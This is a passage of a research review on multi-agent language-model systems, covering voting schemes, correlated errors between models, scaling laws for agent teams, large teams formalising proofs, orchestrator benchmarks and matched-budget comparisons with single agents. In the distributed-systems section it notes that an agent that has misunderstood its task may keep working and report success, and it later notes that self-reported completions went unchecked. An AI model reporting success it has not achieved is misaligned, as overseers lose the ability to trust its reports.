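| 14 (224) | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 (255) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 (288) | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 (323) | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting worked almost perfectly for puzzles with 14 and 16 pieces but never for 15 or 17. If errors were spread evenly, success would fall steadily as the puzzle got longer. Most steps were nearly free of errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. These puzzles are also thousands of times shorter than MAKER's, so length was not the main obstacle.

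LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, gives agents a little more context at difficult steps. It works as follows:

1. Several copies of the model each answer the current step. If they all agree, the program accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, agents write out eight steps at a time, some from the current position and some from the one before. The program discards any answer that conflicts with the moves already made.
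3. The program counts the votes for the current step only, until one move is ahead by three.

An agent that has to continue for eight steps can notice that its first move leads nowhere and correct it. LEAD also raised the success rate of OpenAI's smaller o4-mini from 0% to 76% on puzzles with 13 pieces. With the open-weight model Qwen3 at 14 pieces, however, LEAD solved 84% of the puzzles, while plain voting solved all of them. LEAD can't help when every copy gives the same wrong answer, because it looks ahead only after the copies disagree.

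The difficult steps differed greatly between models. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a mixture of models might therefore do better, though they did not test one.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models' errors overlap a great deal on questions of knowledge and judgement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, where good models would agree on the right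 answer and be marked wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* expresses such overlap as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives their worth as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.391 for a panel of nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes (9 / 4.13). At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. About half of these errors came from a shared bias toward seeing contradictions that weren't there.

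Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but it may not do much about shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ both accept the same false claim:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁)) · √(e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces them further, to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type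 of classifier, they rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Correlations between pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails. In the example below, two groups of three models answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise measure is the same for both groups. But a perfect selector could get all four questions right in group 1 and only three in group 2, while a majority vote gets one right in group 1 and three in group 2.

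Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, although a system that merges the answers into a new one can exceed this limit. All 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen problems is few enough that faulty answer keys or grading could affect the result, and Chen had already replaced one grading program that mis-scored wordy answers.

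Voting also tends to fall well short of the limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Besides sharing errors, weaker models probably outvoted the best one on some questions.

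### Who divides the task?

Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and put the strategy in every prompt. The agents alternated between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that did not involve it. Small models were good enough because each step only required applying this rule to a short list of disks. On the hard steps of Checkers Jumping, a much stronger model failed even with the strategy in its prompt.

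A program of a few lines can apply the same rule and print all the moves within seconds. Pushkin and Abbé point out that models that fail to write out such solutions move by move can write the program. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but reply that they wanted a task they could make as long as they liked, to test how reliably language models carry out instructions. They demand no mistakes, although most real work may tolerate a few, because this exposes rare errors that would otherwise go unnoticed and because some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any.

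These replies justify the puzzle as a test of reliability, but they don't support the paper's claim of a "multi-agent advantage", meaning the ability to solve a problem that no single agent can. A single agent that can run code solves the puzzle easily. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that agents limited to tiny steps would be easier to audit and control, a claim that doesn't depend on the puzzle.

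The method has three requirements that many tasks don't meet. Someone has to know how to split the work, the right answer to each step has to be the most common one, and the program has to recognise when two answers are the same. A program can compare puzzle moves exactly, but this doesn't work for paragraphs of a report because two good ones almost never have the same wording. Meyerson and colleagues propose using a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, though that model would also make errors.

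They did try one task, multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, without supplying the split. Agents proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for recombining the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. The system repeated this on each part, to a fixed depth of five. Agents then solved the smallest problems, and further votes decided the answers and how to combine them. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini. As k rose, the system reached a perfect score on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers, both well above a single agent's scores.

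This is evidence that agents can sometimes find the split themselves, but the problem was multiplication, which schools teach as a series of steps. Voting also takes many model calls. If a problem is split completely and k is 3, one multiplication takes more than 700 calls, while a calculator does it in one operation. Cognizant describes the next step as applying the approach to planning and generating ideas.

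Work in 2026 has begun to describe mathematically how tasks behave when their parts depend on one another. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) adapt the theory of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. They treat a task as a set of yes-or-no claims, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. Some agents judge a single claim, and others check whether a group of claims is consistent.

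If a check on steps 1, 2 and 3 passes, all three are valid. If it fails and the agents already know that steps 1 and 2 are valid, step 3 must be wrong. But if step 2 is also undecided, the agents can't tell from this check whether step 2, step 3 or both are wrong. Some groups of claims stay undecided in this way however many more messages the agents exchange, and the remedy is to add checks that overlap differently. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove formulas for the share of claims that stay undecided in very large networks. They also show that abstaining agents, checks that return nothing and lost messages are different problems, which designers have to fix separately.

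If all the agents answer the same question and their errors are independent, majority voting is enough and it hardly matters which agents communicate with each other. Each step of MAKER comes close to this case. The theory for more complicated tasks, however, assumes that any answer an agent gives is correct, so it leaves out confident mistakes and correlated failures. MAKER's red flags turn some wrong answers into missing ones, which the theory allows for. But the agents that misread the list of disks at step 10,241 gave short, correctly formatted answers, and no red flag removed them.

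## Working in parallel: speed, cost and conflicts

The moves in MAKER's puzzle had to happen in order. Several copies of the model could vote on one move at the same time, but voting on the next move could not start until that vote had settled the position of the disks. At one second per move, a million moves take about 12 days, however many agents vote. Other jobs are easier to split. Twenty agents can read twenty documents at once and may finish much sooner than one agent, though they may also use more tokens.

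### Teams as distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that do one job together by exchanging messages, such as the machines behind a search engine. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that teams of language-model agents have the same four basic properties:

- Independence: each agent has its own context and sees only part of the state of the job.
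- Communication: agents learn what the others are doing through messages.
- Concurrency: agents work at the same time, so one may act on old information or overwrite another's work.
- Fallibility: any agent can stall or make a mistake, and the mistake can spread.

Nothing in this list rules out a central coordinator, so the theory covers teams with an orchestrator as well as leaderless swarms.

The comparison fails in two ways. Computers exchange messages in fixed formats, whereas agents write to each other in ordinary language, which they can misunderstand. The theory also often assumes clear-cut failures, such as a machine crashing, which other machines can detect when a reply doesn't arrive. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and report success, so someone has to check its work to catch the mistake.

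### The limits on speed

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and one of those hours is work that can't be split, such as planning. Five agents can share the other nine hours of work and finish it in 1.8 hours. The job then takes 2.8 hours, so five agents are about 3.6 times as fast as one, not five times.

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of agents, the speed-up is

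S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

| Share that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Under Amdahl's law an extra agent may be useless, but it never slows the team down, because the formula leaves out the cost of coordination. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law includes it:

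S(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α measures how much agents wait for something only one of them can use at a time, and β measures the overhead of keeping every agent up to date with every other. If β is 0 and α is 1 − p, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If β is above 0, its term grows roughly with the square of the team's size, so adding agents eventually slows the work down. The example below uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, chosen only for illustration.

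| Agents | Amdahl's law (p = 90%) | Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 0.9 |

The best team size is √((1 − α)/β), or between six and seven agents in this example. Fifty agents are slower than one.

Designers can reduce β by limiting which agents have to communicate with each other. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, but if one agent leads and the others communicate only with it, there are 19 links. A shared record that every agent reads and updates has a similar effect, as does an ant trail. Either solution can raise α, though, because agents may have to wait for the leader or the record.

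### Twenty functions and up to five agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write 20 small Python functions for a mathematics library, a sales-data analysis or a drawing program. Every function had its own file, an exact specification and a set of tests. In each version of a job, some functions formed a chain, each depending on the one before it, and the rest were independent. The researchers ran every combination five times.

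| Version | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's law, 5 agents | Best possible, 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column assumes that all functions take equally long to write and that coordination takes no time. Its figures are higher than Amdahl's because Amdahl's law assumes that the other agents wait while the serial part runs. In these jobs, one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. Mieczkowski and colleagues treat Amdahl's law as an upper bound, but a team that reached that bound on these jobs could still have been faster.

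In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions to the agents before the start and gave the whole chain to one agent. The speed-ups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with teams gaining most on the highly parallel jobs and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. But the typical speed-up on the highly parallel jobs was 2.19 times, significantly below the law's prediction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly below the prediction.

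In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and sent each other messages about who would do what.

| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Agents chose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest member, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was therefore slower than a single agent. Its members sometimes edited the same file at the same time, overwrote a teammate's files, or started a function before the ones it depended on existed. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first function in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. The nine identical agents that all chose service A failed in the same way.

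Self-organising teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with the size of the team. They had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens without finishing anything. For 13 rounds in a row, one Claude agent sent the same message saying it was still blocked. Teams with assigned work could waste tokens too. In one Gemini run on a mixed job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many congratulated a teammate on finishing a function.

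The one clear advantage of letting agents choose their work was that a faster agent could take over unfinished functions, whereas a team with fixed assignments had to wait for a slow member. This saved about a second per round, too little to make up for the conflicts.

Working faster usually took more tokens. On the highly serial jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organising teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speed did not increase.

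The comparison favoured assigned work in one respect, because the program knew all the dependencies in advance and used no tokens to plan. A language model acting as orchestrator would have to work out the dependencies and might get them wrong. Two other choices may have made the self-organising teams look better than they were. The researchers repeated runs that did not finish within the allowed number of rounds, and all 91 retries were for self-organising teams. They also counted a function as finished when an agent reported that it was, without checking at the end that it passed its tests.

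The functions were also very small. A message about who does what adds a lot of work relative to writing a function of a few lines, but little relative to a task that takes an hour, so larger tasks might preserve more of the speed-up. The self-organising teams were not swarms in the strict sense, because every agent saw the full list of functions and who was working on each. The agents still got in one another's way, even though they had more information than an ant has.

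Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Agents cooperate efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse when they are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### A thousand agents on one proof

The largest agent teams with published details have worked on formal proofs. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The work divides unusually well because an agent can use a result as soon as someone has written down its exact statement, even if another agent is still proving it. Much of the work can therefore run in parallel, even when one result depends on another. The checker also catches the confident mistakes that make agents harder to manage than machines.

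Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way.

Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The remedy was Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it had been split into. Any agent could split a statement further or use the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had a separate file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same one.

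Martin and colleagues at Anthropic later repeated the task without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. They used 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The agents received 60 statements to prove (59 milestones and the theorem itself), a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions, and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had already proved. The team worked as follows:

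1. The lead split the problem into parts and assigned them to helpers.
2. Agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a shared database.
3. Each agent wrote and checked its proofs in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine, and on its own branch, a separate copy of the project's files.
4. Agents submitted finished work to the main copy, where a grader checked it.

This design avoids several of the conflicts in the experiment with 20 functions. Agents with separate branches cannot overwrite one another's changes while they work. The database can stop two agents from claiming the same task because it handles simultaneous updates as transactions, which are sets of changes that take effect completely or not at all.

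Martin's team had first put all the agents on one shared machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Moving the agents to separate machines solved this problem, which corresponds to Gunther's α.

The 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the earlier team. They used about a third as many output tokens, roughly 2 billion instead of 6 billion, and their proof was one seventh as long. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the size of the team, because the agents also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

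The number of agents also grew by a larger factor than the speed did. If the earlier team had 50 agents, for example, it used about 13,000 agent-hours, while the larger team used 28,700. The 1,000 agents wrote about 2 million tokens each, or 19 per second, which is slow for a language model. They probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check their work or for a new task.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 2 billion would cost a customer about $80,000. Input tokens, at $8 per million, would add to this, perhaps by a lot, since agents read much more than they write. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 230 days to write 2 billion tokens. It might need fewer tokens, because it would not have to coordinate with teammates or repeat their work, but on a job this large even a team that wastes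 tokens can save months.

The 1,000-agent team was partly a swarm. The helpers were interchangeable, and the database and the main copy of the proof worked like trails, since agents could build on the work of others they never contacted. But one lead divided the work, and the 60 statements fixed much of the route in advance.

### Human planners and larger numbers

Humans did more of the planning in a bigger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The staff gave the agents a blueprint at the start to work from. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have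 published it as a map of the proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

| | Fermat, first proof | Fermat, second proof | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Who divided the work | Agents, through a shared graph, with some direction from a researcher | A lead agent, from 60 given statements | Axiom's staff and a blueprint, with agents filling in the proofs |

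The number of lines is a poor measure of a team's productivity, as the two proofs of Fermat's theorem show. Of the three projects, Axiom's is organised least like a swarm, although only its makers use the word.

OpenAI says a still larger group of its agents, 10,000 in all, solved a major open problem in 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, about 30 times as many as the second proof of Fermat's theorem took. Finding a new proof differs from formalising a known one because nobody can give the agents a reliable list of milestones.

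Teams for everyday programming are much smaller and usually have a leader too. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates with specialised roles. Programmers were already calling such teams swarms.

### How well models lead a team

If most of these teams depend on a leader, their speed and cost depend on how well a language model can lead. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this. It shares its name with the 2025 benchmark described earlier, which tested agents that had only a local view and no leader. The 2026 paper uses "agent swarm" for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which one orchestrator creates specialised sub-agents during the job and runs them in parallel.

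The benchmark has eight kinds of task with 50 examples each. In one, the team must find and download the right files from a simulated website full of near-duplicates. In others, the team answers questions about more than 24 long documents, finds the cause of a software failure, or searches the web to fill in a table. The orchestrator is not allowed to use tools or solve the task itself, and it does not see all of the material. It chooses models for its sub-agents from a fixed pool of six smaller ones.

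| Orchestrator | Average score over the eight tasks | Score on file downloads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 40.6 | 67.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 25.2 | 21.7 |
| No orchestrator: GPT-5 mini alone | 24.4 | 45.7 |

GPT-5 mini had the best average of the six smaller models working alone. With a strong orchestrator, teams of these models did much better than any of them alone. With the weakest orchestrator, the average was hardly better, and the team did much worse on downloads than GPT-5 mini alone. Gao and colleagues tested only the small models alone, so the scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 would have done better without a team. Newer models have replaced most of these orchestrators, and the differences between the orchestrators are more informative than their scores.

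Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, unsurprisingly for a model rewarded in training for creating them, but it did not save the most time. Gao and colleagues measure the time saved by dividing how long a run would have taken with its pieces in sequence by how long it actually took. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratio with only a moderate number of sub-agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had at least as high a ratio as Kimi K2.5 while running fewer at once. Because the ratio compares each run with a serial version of itself, it does not show whether a single agent would have been faster than the team.

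Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2.5 works up to 4.5 times faster with sub-agents than as a single agent. Amdahl's law could explain this limit even if the orchestration were flawless. If 22% of the work cannot run in parallel, the speed-up cannot exceed about 4.5 times, however many sub-agents there are. Planning the job and combining the results probably both fall into that share, because the orchestrator does them alone.

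Gao and colleagues used a language model to grade how well each orchestrator split the task, delegated the parts and merged the results. Merging consistently got the lowest grades. The problem was worst in writing long survey articles and filling tables from web searches, where the orchestrator has to turn many partial drafts or findings into one consistent article or table, and adding sub-agents gives it more to merge.

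Running sub-agents in parallel did not always improve the answers. Gao and colleagues compared their system with AOrchestra, which also creates sub-agents during the job but runs them one after another. With GPT-5.4 as the lead agent in both, the parallel system scored 48.8 against 36.0 on questions about long documents and 48.2 against 43.6 on survey articles. The two were about level on web searches (38.7 against 38.6), and the serial system scored slightly higher on software failures (10.7 against 10.0). The systems differ in other ways too, so parallel work may not explain the gains on the first two tasks.

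Spending more did not reliably help either. Higher cost generally went with better results on competition mathematics and file downloads, but on five of the other tasks some cheaper runs came close to the best results. Weak orchestrators often cost more because they repeated work and needed more exchanges with their sub-agents.

Gao and colleagues then gave the orchestrator notes from earlier runs. The notes contained general plans for each kind of task, short practical tips, and a profile of each sub-agent model's strengths. With them, GPT-5.4's scores rose by 6.5 points on survey articles, 6.4 on software failures, 2.9 on web searches and 0.3 on long documents. The same notes helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 cases. Because the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

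Removing the model profiles lowered the average the most, by 2.5 points. An orchestrator with a mixed team needs information about its members, a requirement that a swarm of identical units avoids.

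## Ensemble against single agent at a matched budget

A team of agents can be worth using for its speed even if its answers are no better than a single agent's. Testing whether the team's answers are better requires a matched budget, which gives the team and the single agent the same total computation.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The current version covers 260 configurations, each of which combines one arrangement of agents, one language model and one benchmark. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three agents did the work in each team:

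- Independent: the agents have no contact, and the system joins their answers together at the end.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs the agents for up to five rounds and checks their work.
- Decentralised: the agents exchange findings with one another in three rounds of debate.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who also exchange some messages directly.

The table compares three of these teams' average success rates with the single agent's. The differences are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means 63.1% for the team against 34.9% for the single agent.

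| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

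Hybrid teams had the smallest losses on planning (−39.1%) and software repair (−2.1%). The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, with a typical uncertainty of ±20 percentage points, so the slight losses on software repair could be noise.

Judging from the logs, the extremes probably differ so much because financial questions divide more naturally than planning tasks. In the planning tasks, an agent crafts items in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the lookup to one agent, had a second check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary. For a financial question, one agent can study the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations.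 A single agent has to work through these sources one at a time and tends to explore too few of them.

### How well the budgets matched

Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but other figures in the paper suggest that the teams used more computation. The single agent was limited to 10 steps, the decentralised team to 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps each), and the centralised team to 45 plus the orchestrator's steps. The teams also used far more turns in practice.

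| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Success rate, all tasks | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |

The single agent also achieved about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, although their success rates were nearly equal, so the two could not have used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the matching counted only the tokens agents used for reasoning, not those they used to read one another's messages.

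Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, rates the matching as approximate and proposes a rule for such cases. A team's win is evidence that coordination helped only if the single agent had at least as much computation, and a team's failure to win is evidence against coordination if the single agent had no more computation than the team. By this rule, the large losses on planning are solid evidence against coordination, because the teams lost despite using more turns. The gain on financial analysis is weaker evidence for it, since a single agent with three attempts might have closed part of the gap. Agents that worked independently and never communicated achieved about 70% of the centralised team's gain on that benchmark. Its answers are scored against experts' rubrics, so three answers joined together may simply have covered more of the points.

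### Falling returns for stronger agents

Teams helped less when the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once the single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen in a discussion. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer 30% of the time and a right agent switches to a wrong answer 10% of the time. If half the agents start out right, one round raises their accuracy from 50% to 60%. If 90% start out right, it falls to 84%, because far more agents can switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The break-even point is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

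The software and command-line benchmarks offer some support for the 45% figure. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the best of the four teams beat the single agent when the single agent scored below 45% and failed to beat it when it scored above. The exception was GPT-5 on software repair, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a decentralised team. But with 20 tasks each, noise alone would produce part of this pattern, because a lucky score makes the single agent harder to beat and an unlucky one makes it easier.

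The exact threshold is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculated it from an equation fitted to all 260 results, dividing the effect of adding agents by the rate at which that effect shrinks as the single agent improves. Their estimate of the effect of adding agents is 0.040, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero. They call falling returns their most robust finding, but the p-value they cite for it (0.004) is for a different term, which shows only that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent does well. The p-value for the falling-returns term is 0.105, above the usual 0.05 cutoff, once the test allows for results from the same benchmark being related.

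The equation explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

The full equation nevertheless picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It can do this despite inaccurate score predictions because choosing an arrangement only requires ranking them correctly. If the equation predicts 30% for a single agent and 40% for a team, and the true scores are 50% and 60%, it is off by 20 points on both but still correctly picks the team.

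The held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks and the same models, so the test was fairly easy. Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on web browsing with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The equation selected the hybrid team for all three. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, while the best arrangement for each model, always centralised or decentralised, scored between 48% and 50%. As single agents, GPT-5.2 scored 45%, Gemini 3 Pro 36% and Gemini 3 Flash 34%, so the strongest single agent again gained least from a team.

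### Two misreadings

This study's much-repeated finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Centralised teams had 4.4 on the same measure. The figure can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks. Independent agents failed on 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as many, and the ratios for the multi-agent teams range from only about 1.1 to 1.3.

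The other mistake is to treat the independent arrangement as a test of voting. The system combined the three answers without comparing them, so one agent's wrong answer stayed in the result even if the other two were right. A majority vote would have discarded it, as the votes in MAKER did.

### When one agent matches the team

Many teams beat a single answer from one agent but lose to a vote among several agents. In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and two rounds of debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote over the debaters' first answers was right 74.7% of the time and used fewer tokens than the full debate.

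Even a vote of five is a cheaper opponent than the debate deserves. With K agents and T rounds, in which every agent reads the others' latest answers, a debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

independent answers, where r is the share of a call's tokens that the answer takes up. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this is 10 + 10 = 20. A debate of this kind should therefore have to beat a vote of 20.

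Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower, on average, than single agents that could take several samples or had a matched budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the team was compared with a vote or another baseline that used several samples.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested one agent and five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. All had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The four models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6%, and the best team 42.3%. The teams did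 better only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. The limit excluded the tokens that agents spent reading, which favoured the teams.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything an agent has read, and M is a message it writes from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so handing work from agent to agent can only lose information. But the theorem assumes a reader who makes perfect use of C, and language models often overlook things in long or messy text. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing words in the context with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead. With 70% replaced, a team that passed the question through a series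 of steps did clearly better.

### When small teams win

The best evidence for teams comes from longer jobs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics processors or formalising a proof. A program could score every attempt, and only the best one counted. They compared 100 agents working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten, all running the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Each team had no assigned roles or manager, and its members shared a forum where anyone could post notes.

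Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100, the ten teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four.

The reason is statistical. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above. The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary. The table applies this calculation to a machine-learning task.

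| | Mean score | Standard deviation | Attempts with 100 agents | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Team of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92.1 |

Ninety more attempts add only one standard deviation to the expected best, about 12 points for a lone agent, while teamwork raises the mean by 27 points. A single team of 100 gets one attempt, so it gains nothing from the variation between attempts. The formula predicted a 12.7% advantage for the small teams on this task, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. It correctly predicted the winner on nine of the 12 tasks.

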